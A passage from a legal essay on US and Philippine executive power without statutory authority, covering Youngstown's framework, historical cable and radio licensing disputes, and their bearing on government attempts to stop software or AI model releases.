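Justices Harold Burton and Tom Clark also relied on the procedures that Congress had laid down. Burton joined Black's opinion but left open what a president might do about an imminent invasion or attack. Clark agreed only with the result. He believed that the Constitution gives the president extensive authority in a grave national emergency, and that the extent of this authority depends on the seriousness of the situation when Congress has prescribed no procedure. But Congress had prescribed procedures for this crisis, so he applied *Little v. Barreme*, the 1804 case about the captain who followed presidential instructions that went beyond the statute.

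Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. He read the same statutes as a reason to uphold the order. Congress had voted billions of dollars for weapons and set up price controls, and a steel strike would have wrecked the weapons programme. Truman could have avoided the strike by letting the companies raise their prices sharply, but that would have undermined the price controls. Vinson therefore concluded that Truman was executing the laws by keeping the mills open until Congress could act.

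Vinson also denied that Truman had evaded Taft-Hartley. Using the act was optional, and Congress had since allowed a separate procedure for defence disputes, which Truman had used. The union had already delayed its strike for 99 days, longer than the 80 days a court could have ordered. Vinson listed many earlier presidents who had acted first and told Congress later. He accused the majority of reducing the president to a "messenger-boy" who could only recommend laws while a disaster unfolded.

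Vinson's account of Taft-Hartley is fairly persuasive, since Truman did obtain more delay than the act offered. But Vinson explains less well why the end of that delay should give Truman a power that Congress had voted not to give him. His long list of precedents is also weaker than it looks, because many of them involved war, foreign affairs or government property.

Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, counts only Black and Douglas as requiring specific constitutional or statutory authority for a seizure. Clark and the three dissenters accepted that a president could sometimes act without a statute in a grave emergency, while Frankfurter and Burton left at least some of that question open. Truman might therefore have won if Congress had never dealt with the subject. *Youngstown* is a very strong precedent against a president who does what Congress has refused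 to allow, but a weaker one where Congress has done nothing.

### How a court chooses a category

Black's opinion is officially the opinion of the Court, but later courts have mostly followed Jackson's. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas*, Chief Justice John Roberts called Jackson's three categories "the accepted framework" for judging executive action. Because courts use this framework, the category they choose often decides the case.

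A court first looks for a statute that authorizes the order, expressly or by fair implication. If it finds none, it looks for signs that Congress opposed the order. An outright prohibition is the clearest sign. Congress can also refuse a power by implication, either by debating it and voting it down, as it did with the seizure power in 1947, or by setting a procedure for the same problem that leaves the power out. Courts have less reason to infer a refusal when a bill dies in committee, because Congress may have run out of time, been unable to agree, or thought the law unnecessary.

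If the court finds that Congress has neither approved nor refused the action, it examines the president's own powers and any long-standing practice that Congress has accepted. If it finds that Congress has refused, the president must show that the Constitution gives the power to him alone. Four later cases show which facts have mattered.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from the Iran hostage crisis. After Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, President Carter froze Iranian assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on economic measures in foreign emergencies. The American company Dames & Moore sued Iran's atomic energy agency and others for about $3.4 million in unpaid fees, and a court attached property of Iranian banks, holding it to pay any judgment. To free the hostages, the United States agreed to lift such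 attachments, send the frozen assets to Iran and move the claims to an international tribunal.

The Court upheld the lifting of the attachments because the statute let the president "nullify" and "compel" dealings in foreign property. It found that no statute authorized him to suspend the company's lawsuit, but it upheld the suspension because presidents had long settled American claims against foreign governments, with at least ten such agreements since 1952. Congress had accepted the practice in a 1949 act that set up a commission to distribute settlement money, and it had not objected to the agreement with Iran. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow and did not hold that a president may settle any claim he likes.

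In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), President George W. Bush lost because Congress had already limited how he could act. Salim Hamdan, a former driver for Osama bin Laden, faced trial at Guantánamo Bay before a military commission that Bush had set up by order. The military justice code required commissions to follow the rules of ordinary military courts as far as practicable, but Bush's rules allowed officials to exclude Hamdan from parts of his own trial. The Court held that the president could not disregard limits that Congress had validly placed on him, whatever power he might have had without them.

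The decision in *Medellín* depended on the kind of treaty involved. The Congressional Research Service (2008) explains that the International Court of Justice had told the United States to reconsider the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexican nationals, whom officials had not told in time of their right to contact their consulate. President Bush ordered state courts to comply. But the relevant treaties were not "self-executing", so they did not become domestic law without an act of Congress. The Supreme Court reasoned that the Senate had approved the treaties on that understanding, so Bush was acting against the Senate's implied will when he tried to make the judgment binding domestically on his own.

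The government also cited earlier international judgments to show that Congress accepted the practice. The U.S. Supreme Court found that none of them involved a president overriding state law in this way. In one earlier case, the government had told the justices that it could use "only persuasion" to stop Virginia from carrying out an execution. To show that Congress has accepted a practice, a president therefore needs a history of closely similar acts, not just related ones. There may be little such history for a new technology.

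*Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) is an unusual case in which a president acted against a statute and won. Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their birthplace in their passports. The State Department refused to list it for Menachem Zivotofsky because the United States did not then recognize any country's sovereignty over the city. The Court held that the power to recognize foreign states and their territory belongs to the president alone, so Congress could not make him contradict his position in a passport. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of an act of Congress in foreign affairs.

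A president who wanted to stop a domestic sale could hardly use *Zivotofsky*, because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate and foreign commerce. The *Youngstown* opinions also cite an earlier, more similar dispute over a president's attempt to stop a telegraph cable from landing.

### One order under three different laws

Suppose a company invents a handheld device that can open any electronic lock. The president thinks burglars will use it and orders the company not to sell it.

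In one version, Congress has passed a law letting the president ban devices that defeat electronic locks if he finds that they threaten public safety. He makes that finding and issues the order. Jackson's authorization category applies, and the company will probably lose if it argues only that he lacked the power to issue the order. It could still argue that he did not meet the law's conditions, or that the ban violates a constitutional right. If the law referred only to "dangerous goods", the company could also argue that the phrase was too general to cover its device. If the ban had very large economic effects, the company might also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear authorization from Congress.

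Now suppose that no law deals with such devices and Congress has never considered them. The case would fall in the zone of twilight, and the government would have to find its power in the Constitution. It could probably keep the device out of military bases, because the president commands them and may protect federal property. A ban on sales to the public is much harder to defend. Congress has no history of accepting such bans from presidents, and Black would call the order lawmaking. The government would have to rely on the gravity of the danger, as Clark thought it sometimes could. A threatened wave of burglaries is unlikely to be enough, but a court might hesitate to strike down the order if the device could open the locks on nuclear weapons.

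In the last version, Congress has voted down an amendment that would have let the president ban the device, and instead passed a law requiring sellers to record each buyer's name. The president bans the device anyway. The order now falls under opposition, much like Truman's, because Congress refused to grant this power and chose another remedy. The president would have to show that Congress has no authority over the sale of locksmithing tools, and he would almost certainly lose.

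### Do the categories decide anything?

Critics of Jackson's framework argue that it gives judges little guidance on how to decide whether Congress authorized or opposed an order. Because that decision usually makes the outcome obvious, a judge could decide who should win and then choose the category to match.

The cases give this criticism some support. In *Youngstown*, Jackson treated the laws on seizure as evidence that Congress had not left the question open, but in *Dames & Moore* the Court treated laws on closely related matters, none of which authorized the suspension of claims, as a sign that Congress accepted broad presidential discretion. *Medellín* also makes the middle category, the zone of twilight, harder to use. If a president must show a long, unbroken practice to prove that Congress accepted his action, he is close to proving implied authorization, and fewer cases are left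 in the middle category.

Lawyers still disagree about how to classify a presidential order or operation. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Venezuela Legal Defense Rests on Youngstown ‘Gloss’ Idea* (2026), the law professor Franklin Rosenblatt considers the January 2026 invasion of Venezuela, which Congress had neither authorized nor prohibited by statute. He still places it in the category of congressional opposition, because the United States had ratified the UN Charter, which restricts the use of force. He expects the administration's lawyers to rely on past practice and *Curtiss-Wright* instead.

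The best reply is that the framework still limits which arguments count. A president's lawyers have to point to a statute, an accepted practice or a power that belongs to him, and cannot win just by proving that his policy is wise. The facts also explain the different treatment of related statutes. Congress had voted against giving presidents the power that Truman used, whereas it had set up a commission to help carry out the kind of settlement made with Iran. Jackson called his categories "somewhat over-simplified", and the U.S. Supreme Court later described them as points along a spectrum from explicit permission to explicit prohibition.

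This reply is convincing when Congress has voted on the power in question, because both sides can check the record, but much less so when Congress has done nothing. Jackson acknowledged this when he wrote that in the zone of twilight the result would probably depend more on "the imperatives of events" than on "abstract theories of law".

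## Telegraph cables and radio: two early attempts to control private technology

Presidents decided which foreign telegraph cables could land in the United States for about fifty years before Congress gave them that power. In the 1920s a commerce secretary tried to decide which radio stations could operate, and on what wavelengths, under a statute that turned out not to authorize this. In both cases, an official without clear statutory authority told a private company to stop when it had a new technology ready to use.

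### The French cable and Grant's conditions

By 1866, two submarine telegraph cables, which are insulated wires laid along the seabed, linked Ireland and Newfoundland. Messages that had taken more than a week by ship now crossed the Atlantic in minutes. In 1868 the French government granted a new company a twenty-year monopoly on telegraphy between France and the United States. The company planned to land its cable at Duxbury, Massachusetts, with permission from the state legislature but not from Congress. Its supporters argued that each state owned its own shore, so the company needed nobody else's consent, according to *Reconstruction of Federalism* (2022).

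President Grant's attorney general, Ebenezer Hoar, replied that no state could authorize a telegraph link with a foreign country unless Congress agreed. His argument supported Congress's power, not the president's, and Congress had adjourned until December. The Senate had passed a bill on foreign cables, but it reached the House a day before the session ended.

As the cable ship approached, newspapers speculated that the navy might turn it back. Grant let the cable land in July 1869, after the company agreed to give up its monopoly, accept the terms of the Senate's unfinished bill and obey any rules Congress made later. The company was slow to act, and the French government did not cancel the monopoly until March 1870. Grant had secured the agreement without stopping the cable, and no court considered whether he had the power to stop it.

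In his annual message of December 1875, Grant turned the bargain into a general policy. He would oppose any cable from a country that did not let American cables land and connect with its own lines, and any cable whose owner was free to merge with a competitor. The owner also had to give government messages priority and agree to a limit on its charges. Grant said he would apply these conditions "unless Congress otherwise direct", so he was claiming a power to act only until Congress decided otherwise.

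The lack of a statute in these years is weak evidence that Congress approved. Members introduced many bills and disagreed about whether the shore belonged to the states. The House and Senate did once pass the same bill, but Grant himself kept it from becoming law by letting it lapse unsigned. He did so partly because it did not require foreign governments to give American companies equal treatment.

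### From a bargain to a claim of power

Later administrations mostly kept to Grant's conditions. In 1884 the U.S. State Department applied the rule against monopolies to a planned cable through the Azores. Some companies asked for permission, some got it directly from Congress, and others laid their cables without asking.

The first court to consider the president's power supported it in its opinion but ruled against the government. In 1896 the government sued to stop a French company and its partners from operating a cable between Coney Island and Haiti. In *United States v. La Compagnie Francaise des Cables Telegraphiques*, Judge Lacombe of the Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York wrote that nobody had a right to connect the American shore to a foreign country without the government's consent. If Congress had not acted, he thought, the decision whether to consent "would seem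 to fall within the province of the executive". He also thought the executive could enforce its decision without going to court.

But Lacombe refused the injunction. The companies had already finished the cable, and the government had not shown that using it until trial would do irreparable harm. He added that if the defendants were right that the executive had no say, Congress was in session and could settle the matter. The result therefore did not depend on his remarks about presidential power.

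An attorney general's opinion of 1898 stated the claim without Lacombe's caution. It advised that where Congress had not legislated, the president could keep out a foreign cable or admit it on conditions, because he was responsible for protecting the country's territory and its interests abroad. *The Neutral Use Of Cables*, an article written while several cable bills were pending in Congress, describes this position as executive branch doctrine. Attorney general's opinions guide government officials but do not bind courts.

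Theodore Roosevelt's permit for the first American cable across the Pacific shows why companies accepted presidents' conditions. The Commercial Pacific Cable Company wanted to use depth measurements that a navy ship, the *Nero*, had taken along a possible route, because they would save it months of work. Roosevelt told Congress in December 1902 that he had set conditions covering both the use of the measurements and the landing of the cable, including a maximum rate for commercial messages and an extension of the line from the Philippines to China. He cited Grant's precedent and left Congress free to change the terms. The company accepted the conditions after long deliberation. Its acceptance is weak evidence of the president's power to block a landing, because he was also offering the government's measurements.

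### The Barbados cable

Western Union finally fought back. It had agreed with a British firm, the Western Telegraph Company, that the British company would lay a cable from Brazil to Barbados and Western Union would extend it to Miami Beach. Brazil had given the British company a monopoly on cables between its ports, which kept American companies from running their own line directly to Brazil. Under Grant's rule, that monopoly was a reason to refuse the landing.

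President Wilson refused and sent warships. *Colonia vs the U.S. Navy*, an account by the British telegraphy museum PK Porthcurno, describes how four destroyers met the cable ship *Colonia* off Florida in August 1920. Officers told its captain that they could use force to stop him. But the navy had no authority on the open sea, so the *Colonia* tied the end of the cable to a buoy just outside American waters and laid the rest to Barbados.

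Western Union's president, Newcomb Carlton, called this "the bloodless and historic battle of Miami" in testimony to a Senate subcommittee that December. According to the Morning Oregonian's *Cable War Kept Up* (1920), he said his company had told the State Department about the cable and heard no objection until the warships appeared. He accused the government of protecting All-America Cables, a rival with monopolies of its own in Colombia, Nicaragua and Salvador. Acting Secretary of State Davis replied that the refusal followed American precedent, and that he had called in the navy only when the company seemed ready to ignore a warning.

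The dispute was partly about security. Secretary of State Bainbridge Colby had written to Wilson that the British company delayed Americans' private messages and revealed their contents to help British interests. But much of the argument on both sides was about which company would get the South American business.

Within months, the navy also extended the president's supposed power over foreign cables to a short domestic one, stopping Western Union's work on a line between Miami and Miami Beach. The company's local superintendent said it needed the line for its Key West connection whatever happened to the Barbados cable. Letters printed by George Grafton Wilson in *Landing and Operation of Submarine Cables in the United States* show an admiral refusing to let the work proceed until he had instructions from Washington. In November 1920 the company asked a Washington court to restrain the navy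 secretary and to stop his officers from threatening to destroy the line, according to *Wire Firm Will Fight Daniels*.

Carlton also planned to get around the blockade by joining one of Western Union's three existing cables from Key West to Cuba to the unfinished Barbados line. Wilson revoked the only existing permit for those cables and sent the company a new one covering all three, which it refused. The government then asked a federal court in New York to forbid both the Miami landing and the use of the Cuban route for messages to or from Brazil.

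### Augustus Hand's two questions

In *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co.*, Judge Augustus Hand (1921) first asked whether the president could stop a cable from landing, or control how it operated, without legislation. He then asked whether Congress had already passed a law that let Western Union operate. Everyone agreed that if it had, the company did not need the president's permission.

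On the first question, the government argued that every sovereign nation controls its own shores. Hand accepted that the United States had this power but said this did not show which branch held it. Congress could regulate cables under its power over foreign commerce, and it had often done so. He would not treat "a failure by Congress to exercise its undoubted powers" as proof that the president could act in its place.

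Hand also rejected the comparison with *Neagle* and *Debs*. In those cases, the executive was protecting federal courts and mail service that Congress had established by law. No statute supported the order against Western Union, so the government had to rely on the president's general executive power, his command of the armed forces and his role in treaties and diplomacy.

Hand then reasoned that if a president could keep out a cable on his own authority, as the government claimed, he could also ban opium because it was harmful, or silk and steel because cheap imports might lower American wages. He could presumably also deport any foreigner he considered a menace. The opinion is useful well beyond telegraphy because Hand compared the cable with ordinary goods instead of treating the shoreline as a special case.

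Hand accepted that a president, as commander in chief, could repel a hostile force before Congress declared war, and that courts would probably let him judge whether a danger was imminent. He also left open whether a president could seize cables in an area of active military operations. But the government had argued only that controlling cables would be useful in a war, not that anyone had a hostile purpose in landing this one.

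On February 25, 1921, Hand refused the injunction. His ruling did not order the navy to leave, and its orders from the previous summer still stood. On March 5 a submarine chaser fired a shot across the bow of a Western Union ship about four miles off Miami and arrested the crew, according to the press report *U.S. Sub Chaser Fires Shot at Cable Ship*. Carlton said the ship was only testing the cable. The navy reportedly released the crew the same night.

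### The appeal and its reversal

In *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1921), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit took less than two weeks to uphold Hand's ruling in a short unsigned opinion. The government conceded that Congress had power over cable landings, so its best argument was that presidents had exercised that power for decades and Congress had let them. The judges found the history too mixed to support this argument. Sometimes Congress had given permission, sometimes presidents had, and sometimes companies had landed cables without asking anyone.

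The cable permits were far less regular than the land orders in *Midwest Oil*, and they controlled a private company's property. George Grafton Wilson, however, described government control of cables as settled policy since 1869, apart from a few official rulings that did not fit. The two accounts can be reconciled because the executive had been fairly consistent about the conditions it wanted, but companies had not consistently needed its permission.

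The Second Circuit was more tentative on Hand's second question. Its "inclination" was that the Post Road Act, a telegraph law from the decades after the Civil War, already gave Western Union the right to land its cable. The French company had tried a similar argument in 1869. If the court's reading is correct, Wilson was forbidding something a statute allowed, rather than acting where Congress had been silent. The judges did not develop the point because they wanted the case to reach the Supreme Court before its summer break. They told Hand's court to dismiss the government's suit.

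The case reached the Supreme Court, but the justices never decided it on the merits. In *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Company* (1922), they reversed the appeals court because both sides had agreed to the reversal, and ordered the government's suit dismissed "without prejudice", so the government could sue again.

Western Union had won twice but agreed to give up its victory, most likely because it no longer had much use for it. By then Congress had passed a law requiring the company to get a licence from the president, and the company was waiting for one.

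Because of the reversal, the appeals court's judgment is not binding, and a government lawyer can fairly say that the highest court to consider the case set the ruling aside. But the Supreme Court gave no reason to think the lower judges were wrong, so Hand's opinion is still worth citing for its reasoning, as a lawyer might cite a good article. Justice Jackson cited the case in roughly this way in *Youngstown*. His footnote contrasted it with broad statements of presidential power and noted that the parties had consented to the reversal.

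The executive branch also treated the question as unsettled. In *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States*, Fahy (1941), then assistant solicitor general, advised that the president could censor outgoing cable messages in a national emergency, even though no statute authorized it. He relied on the president's command of the armed forces and on Woodrow Wilson's cable censorship in April 1917, which Congress authorized only later. He did not mention the Western Union case. He recommended a new statute "to put the matter beyond doubt", which suggests that he had some doubt about the president's authority.

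### The Cable Landing License Act

The administration already had a bill before the Senate when Hand ruled, and the litigation gave it a reason to hurry. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes told a House committee that the Western Union case had created an emergency of unusual importance, according to *Foreign Cables* (1921), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Dominion. The law took effect on May 27, 1921, three months after Hand's decision.

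The U.S. Congress's *Act of May 27, 1921* is a good example of specific statutory authority. It names submarine cables and forbids anyone to land or operate one connecting the United States with a foreign country, or one part of the United States with another, without a written licence from the president. It exempts cables that lie entirely within the continental United States. This exemption seems to cover the line between Miami and Miami Beach.

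The president may refuse or revoke a licence on three grounds:

- It would help secure rights for cables in foreign countries.
- It would protect the rights or interests of the United States or its citizens abroad.
- It would promote national security.

The president must first give notice and hold a hearing. He may attach conditions to keep rates and service reasonable, but he cannot give a company exclusive rights. He may stop a company from landing a cable without a licence, and a court may order the company to remove the cable. Anyone who knowingly breaks the law faces a fine of up to $5,000 or a year in prison. The 1920 order provided for no hearing and listed no grounds, and Congress had not made it a crime to disobey the order.

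The government's policy barely changed. In July 1922 Hughes was still withholding the Miami licence until Argentina accepted an arrangement to end the South American monopolies, as he explained in the U.S. State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey)*. The telegram shows that Western Union still needed the president's consent more than a year after its court victories, although the museum's account credits the courts with getting the cable ashore. The act remains in force, and presidents have since delegated their functions under it to the Federal Communications Commission, as the U.S. Code's *Title 47* notes.

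### Radio: a licence the secretary could not refuse

Radio differed from cables because Congress had legislated early. The Radio Act of 1912 forbade anyone to send radio signals across state or national borders without a licence from the commerce secretary. It also let the president close or take over stations in "time of war or public peril or disaster", if he compensated their owners.

President Wilson's first radio controls still closely resembled the cable permits. On August 5, 1914, just after war began in Europe, he ordered American stations not to send or receive messages that would breach the country's neutrality, and the navy enforced the order. The Marconi company objected to the navy's control of its station at Siasconset, on Nantucket. The attorney general advised that the president could close the station or take it over if he thought this necessary to protect relations with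 other countries, so long as no statute restricted him. The navy closed the station that September.

The radio opinion relies on foreign affairs as heavily as the 1898 cable opinion does. Wilson was trying to keep the country out of a war, and a transmitter that could pass on naval intelligence was an obvious concern. The 1912 act also gave him at least an arguable statutory basis. Neither reason would have helped him restrict a domestic station that broadcast music.

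Such stations soon multiplied, and Herbert Hoover, commerce secretary from 1921, had to fit them into a small number of wavelengths. Two stations using the same wavelength in the same area can interfere with each other. When the Intercity Radio Company, which sent radio telegrams from New York, applied to renew its licence, Hoover refused, saying he had no wavelength to give it that would avoid interference.

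In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio* (1923), the federal appeals court in Washington held that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover could not refuse Intercity a license. The Radio Act of 1912 told the secretary to license applicants who met its terms. He could choose the wavelength he thought would cause the least interference, but he could not deny the applicant one. Hoover appealed to the Supreme Court, but Intercity stopped operating and the case ended without a decision.

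For three more years Hoover managed radio largely by consent, holding annual conferences at which broadcasters agreed to share the available wavelengths. Chicago's Zenith Radio Corporation received a licence to broadcast for only two hours on Thursday nights, on a wavelength it shared with a Denver station. Zenith moved to a wavelength that the United States had informally left to Canada, and the government prosecuted the company.

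In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1926), Judge James Wilkerson ruled for Zenith. He found that the 1912 act gave the secretary no power to impose these limits, and he refused to apply a criminal law to conduct that Congress had not clearly forbidden. The decision was hard to reconcile with *Intercity*, which had said that the secretary could choose a station's wavelength, because Wilkerson would not punish a station for leaving the one it was assigned. Hoover asked the Justice Department for advice, and in July 1926 Acting Attorney General William Donovan largely agreed with Wilkerson. Donovan concluded that the secretary could not limit a broadcaster's power or hours either, and suggested that Hoover ask Congress for a new law.

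Hoover gave up trying to control the stations. According to the Supreme Court's account in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), almost 200 new stations had started by the following February, and many existing ones changed wavelength or raised their power as they pleased. Listeners in crowded areas heard overlapping programmes and whistles.

Courts had begun to deal with the problem without Hoover. In November 1926 an Illinois judge protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, WGN, from a newcomer on a nearby wavelength because WGN had been broadcasting first. The economist Thomas Hazlett has argued that such property rights might have resolved the interference, and that Hoover stepped back partly to push Congress into acting. That motive is plausible, since Hoover had wanted a stronger law for years, but Donovan's opinion had also left him with very little to enforce.

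In December 1926 Congress required stations to give up any claim to own a wavelength before they could receive a licence. The Radio Act of February 23, 1927 then created a five-member Federal Radio Commission, which could assign wavelengths, power and hours, and could refuse a licence. It had to base its decisions on the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Applicants could appeal to a court. The commission had no power to censor programmes.

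### Why one power lasted longer than the other

The executive's power over cables lasted almost 52 years, from Grant's bargain to the 1921 act. Hoover's power over radio had a stronger legal basis but lasted only about five years, and a court ruled against part of it after two. Cables were expensive to lay, so few companies laid them, and each cable had to come ashore at a fixed place where a destroyer could block it. The companies also needed the government's help abroad, which gave them good reason to accept its terms. Hoover had to deal with hundreds of radio stations, and a broadcaster could break his rules by turning a dial.

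Wilson's power over telegraph cables and Hoover's over radio both failed when a company chose to contest the terms rather than accept them. Wilson claimed constitutional authority and lost because he had neither a statute nor a settled practice to support him. Hoover had a statute, but it allowed him only to issue licences, not to refuse them. An official who relies on a general statute today can run into the same problem, because the power to regulate an activity does not always include the power to stop it.

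Congress acted three months after Hand's decision and about ten months after *Zenith*, but it was already considering legislation before each ruling. The cable bill was before the Senate in December 1920, after half a century of failed attempts, and the House passed a radio bill in March 1926, a month before *Zenith*. Congress could put off deciding how much power to give officials while they could still get their way informally, but the court defeats made it harder to delay.

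### How far the comparison reaches software

A president has some grounds for restricting cables that he would not have for restricting software. A foreign cable physically crosses the border, and the one at Miami depended on a monopoly that another government had granted. Neither is true of a program that an American company sells to American customers. If the president had no clear power to keep out a cable backed by a foreign monopoly, he should find it harder to justify stopping a domestic sale. Sales to foreign customers are closer to the cable cases, though Hand thought that even in those cases the power over foreign commerce belonged to Congress.

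The main reason for regulating radio doesn't apply to software. Hoover had to choose between stations because they could not all use the same wavelength, but a million people can run the same program without interfering with one another. The government would need some other danger to justify a licensing law, and it could not rely on that danger to impose licensing without a law. Wilkerson ruled for Zenith in 1926 even though interference was a real problem.

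The case for quick executive action is stronger for software, because published code and model weights can't be recalled. Western Union's cable could stay on its buoy while lawyers argued, and the navy could come back for it the next day. The risk of an irreversible release is a good reason for Congress to grant an emergency power in advance, with a short time limit. It doesn't show that the president already has one, since Hand made exceptions for hostile forces and military operations but not for decisions that are hard to reverse.

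## Executive power without statute in the Philippines, France and the United Kingdom

Truman had to return the steel mills he had seized, and the government lost the Miami cable case, because no statute authorized the president's actions in either case. Some other countries give the executive more power to act without a statute. The Philippine Supreme Court has held that presidents have powers beyond those listed in the constitution, and French judges have let the government make national safety rules on its own authority. British ministers still use some powers that once belonged to the monarch. But courts in all three countries have limited these powers, and governments usually reach those limits quite soon when they give orders to private businesses.

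### Keeping Marcos out of the Philippines

Ferdinand Marcos ruled the Philippines for twenty years, partly under martial law, until a popular uprising drove him into exile in February 1986. Three years later he was dying in Hawaii and wanted to return, but his successor, Corazon Aquino, refused to let him or his family back in. No statute gave her that power, and the 1987 constitution allowed limits on the right to travel only for national security, public safety or public health, "as may be provided by law". Marcos asked the Supreme Court to order officials to issue the travel documents.

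In *Marcos v. Manglapus* (1989), the Supreme Court of the Philippines ruled for President Aquino by eight votes to seven. Justice Irene Cortes, writing for the majority, asked first whether the president had the power to keep Marcos out of the country, and then whether Aquino had used it arbitrarily.

The Philippine constitution gives the president "the executive power" without defining it, and lists particular powers, such as commanding the army and granting pardons. Cortes noted that the Court had read a grant of legislative power in 1910 as a grant of all legislative power, and she saw no reason to treat executive power differently. Some of the listed powers, such as conducting foreign relations, do not involve carrying out any law. She concluded that executive power was more than enforcing statutes and more than the listed powers combined.

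So far this is close to Hamilton's argument about the American presidency. But Cortes also relied on the constitution's statement of principles, under which the government's prime duty is to serve and protect the people, and promoting the general welfare is essential to democracy. She admitted that these were ideals, but thought a president had to act on them, and from this she derived a "residual power to protect the general welfare of the people". She borrowed Theodore Roosevelt's idea of the president as the people's steward, and said the president also had a duty to use this power.

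The opinion is weakest where it infers a power from a duty. The constitution places the duty on the government as a whole, so it does not show which branch may choose the means. Cortes made a stronger argument in a footnote, where she pointed out that the Philippines has a single national government with general powers, unlike the federal government of the United States. The American objection that only the states hold the police power therefore does not apply there, although the Philippine Congress still makes the laws.

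Cortes avoided the words "as may be provided by law" by holding that the right to return to one's own country is separate from the right to travel. In her view, the right to return came from international law, which protects people only against losing it arbitrarily. That left open whether a president could restrict ordinary travel without a statute. In *Genuino v. De Lima* (2018), the Court struck down the justice department's travel bans because no statute authorized them.

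The majority rejected the government's argument that judges could not examine the danger of Marcos's return at all, because the 1987 constitution requires courts to check every branch for "grave abuse of discretion". But to decide whether Aquino had acted arbitrarily, the justices asked only whether there were facts on which she could have based her decision. They heard from the military in a closed session of about two hours, with one lawyer present for Marcos. The majority accepted that his return might be too much for a country already facing communist rebels, separatists and plotters in the army.

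Justice Isagani Cruz, who attended the same briefing, thought the government had "failed dismally" to show a threat. Justice Hugo Gutierrez recalled that the chief of staff had assured the Court that a combined rebellion would not succeed. Gutierrez also worried that a government could call any troublesome person a catalyst, and he warned that after denying a passport it might go on to close a newspaper.

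Justice Abraham Sarmiento dissented, voting to let Marcos return. The 1973 constitution, under which Marcos had governed, allowed limits on travel whenever they were "necessary" for national security. The 1987 constitution required a law for such limits, and Sarmiento concluded that its drafters had taken the president "out of the picture". His argument is the best of the dissents because it relies on a change the drafters made.

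Support for some unwritten power was wider than the vote suggests, because at least one dissenter accepted it. Justice Teodoro Padilla believed that the government could restrict travel for national security "with or without restricting legislation", but he voted for Marcos because he found the evidence too speculative.

Cortes wrote that the case was unique and "should not create a precedent". Marcos died two weeks later, and Aquino kept his body out of the country too. When the Court refused that October to reconsider its decision, it added that the residual power was different from the power to legislate that Marcos had given himself in 1976. This distinction seriously limits a president who wants to control a technology, because a rule about what companies may release looks much more like a law than a decision to refuse one family entry at the border.

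### An identity system and private businesses

In December 1996 President Fidel Ramos signed an administrative order, *Adoption of a National Computerized Identification Reference System* (1996). The order would have given people a single reference number linking their records across government agencies, and used biometric data such as fingerprints to identify them. Senator Blas Ople sued, arguing that only Congress could create such a system.

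In *Ople v. Torres* (1998), the Supreme Court of the Philippines ended a project to set up an identity system by administrative order. Justice Reynato Puno held that an administrative order may only carry out a law, and no law had set up such a system. The government cited the Administrative Code of 1987 as authority, but Puno answered that the code is a general law about how the government is organized. He thought it was for Congress to decide how much privacy to give up for security and convenience.

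Six of the fourteen justices dissented. Justice Santiago Kapunan saw the order as an ordinary effort to cut red tape in offices that the president heads. Mendoza (1998), in *Ople v. Torres*, found nothing in the order's text that violated anyone's privacy. The dissenters also argued that the order imposed no duty on the public. Puno replied that nobody can avoid dealing with the government, so a card that people need for basic services is compulsory in practice. A company could use the same reasoning against an order that only "advises" it to hold back a product, if officials make it very hard for companies that ignore the advice to do business.

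Puno gave a second reason for striking down the order, which would have applied even if Ramos had not needed a statute. The order did not specify the biometric methods or who could see the data, and it did not limit the purposes for which officials could use the data. The Court held that when a government restricts a fundamental right, it must show a compelling interest and draw the restriction narrowly.

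The Court dealt directly with private business eight years later. On February 24, 2006, President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo declared a national emergency over an alleged coup plot. Police broke up rallies and raided the offices of the *Daily Tribune*, an opposition newspaper, and officials warned other media that the government might take them over. Her proclamation cited a section of the constitution that lets "the State" temporarily take over or direct private utilities and businesses "affected with public interest" during an emergency.

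The dispute was over who "the State" refers to in the section. De Leon (2025) reads the section as allowing Congress to grant emergency powers, and the Supreme Court of the Philippines took the same view in *David v. Macapagal-Arroyo* (2006). It held that a president can declare an emergency alone and call out the army against lawless violence, but needs an act of Congress to take over a business. Without one, the president also cannot decide which kinds of business the section covers or when conditions are bad enough to use it. The Court also said that no emergency, including martial law, would let the president issue decrees with the force of a statute.

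*David* is a much better guide to a release restriction than *Manglapus*, because an order to keep a product off the market directs how a business operates. If a president needs a statute to direct an electricity company's operations during an attempted coup, she probably also needs one to stop a software company from releasing a product in calmer times.

The Philippine Congress can supply the authority in advance. After two typhoons in 2009, President Arroyo ordered oil companies to freeze their prices. She relied on a 1998 law that let the energy department take over or direct oil companies in an emergency. Pilipinas Shell sued, and two lower courts found the provision unconstitutional. The Supreme Court of the Philippines (2023) repeated that a takeover requires Congress's approval. But it held that Congress had given that approval in the 1998 law, which named the industry and the kind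 of control, so the department could use the president's takeover power.

The Court's 2019 decision on Boracay is more helpful to a president. In 2018 President Rodrigo Duterte closed the resort island to tourists for six months to clean up its polluted waters, and hotels and tour operators lost their income. The Court upheld the closure as a use of the police power. But the majority relied on environmental and disaster statutes, so the case shows how broadly the Court read general statutes, not what a president can do without one.

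### France: a driving licence without a statute

The French executive has an older and better settled power to make rules for public safety. The Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, recognized this power in a case about cars.

An 1899 decree by the French president required drivers to hold a certificate, which the local prefect could take away after repeated offences. In 1913 the prefect in Paris withdrew the certificate of a driver named Labonne. Labonne argued that the decree was unlawful because parliament had never authorized it. His argument had some merit, since the statutes of the time gave responsibility for road safety to mayors and prefects, not to the president.

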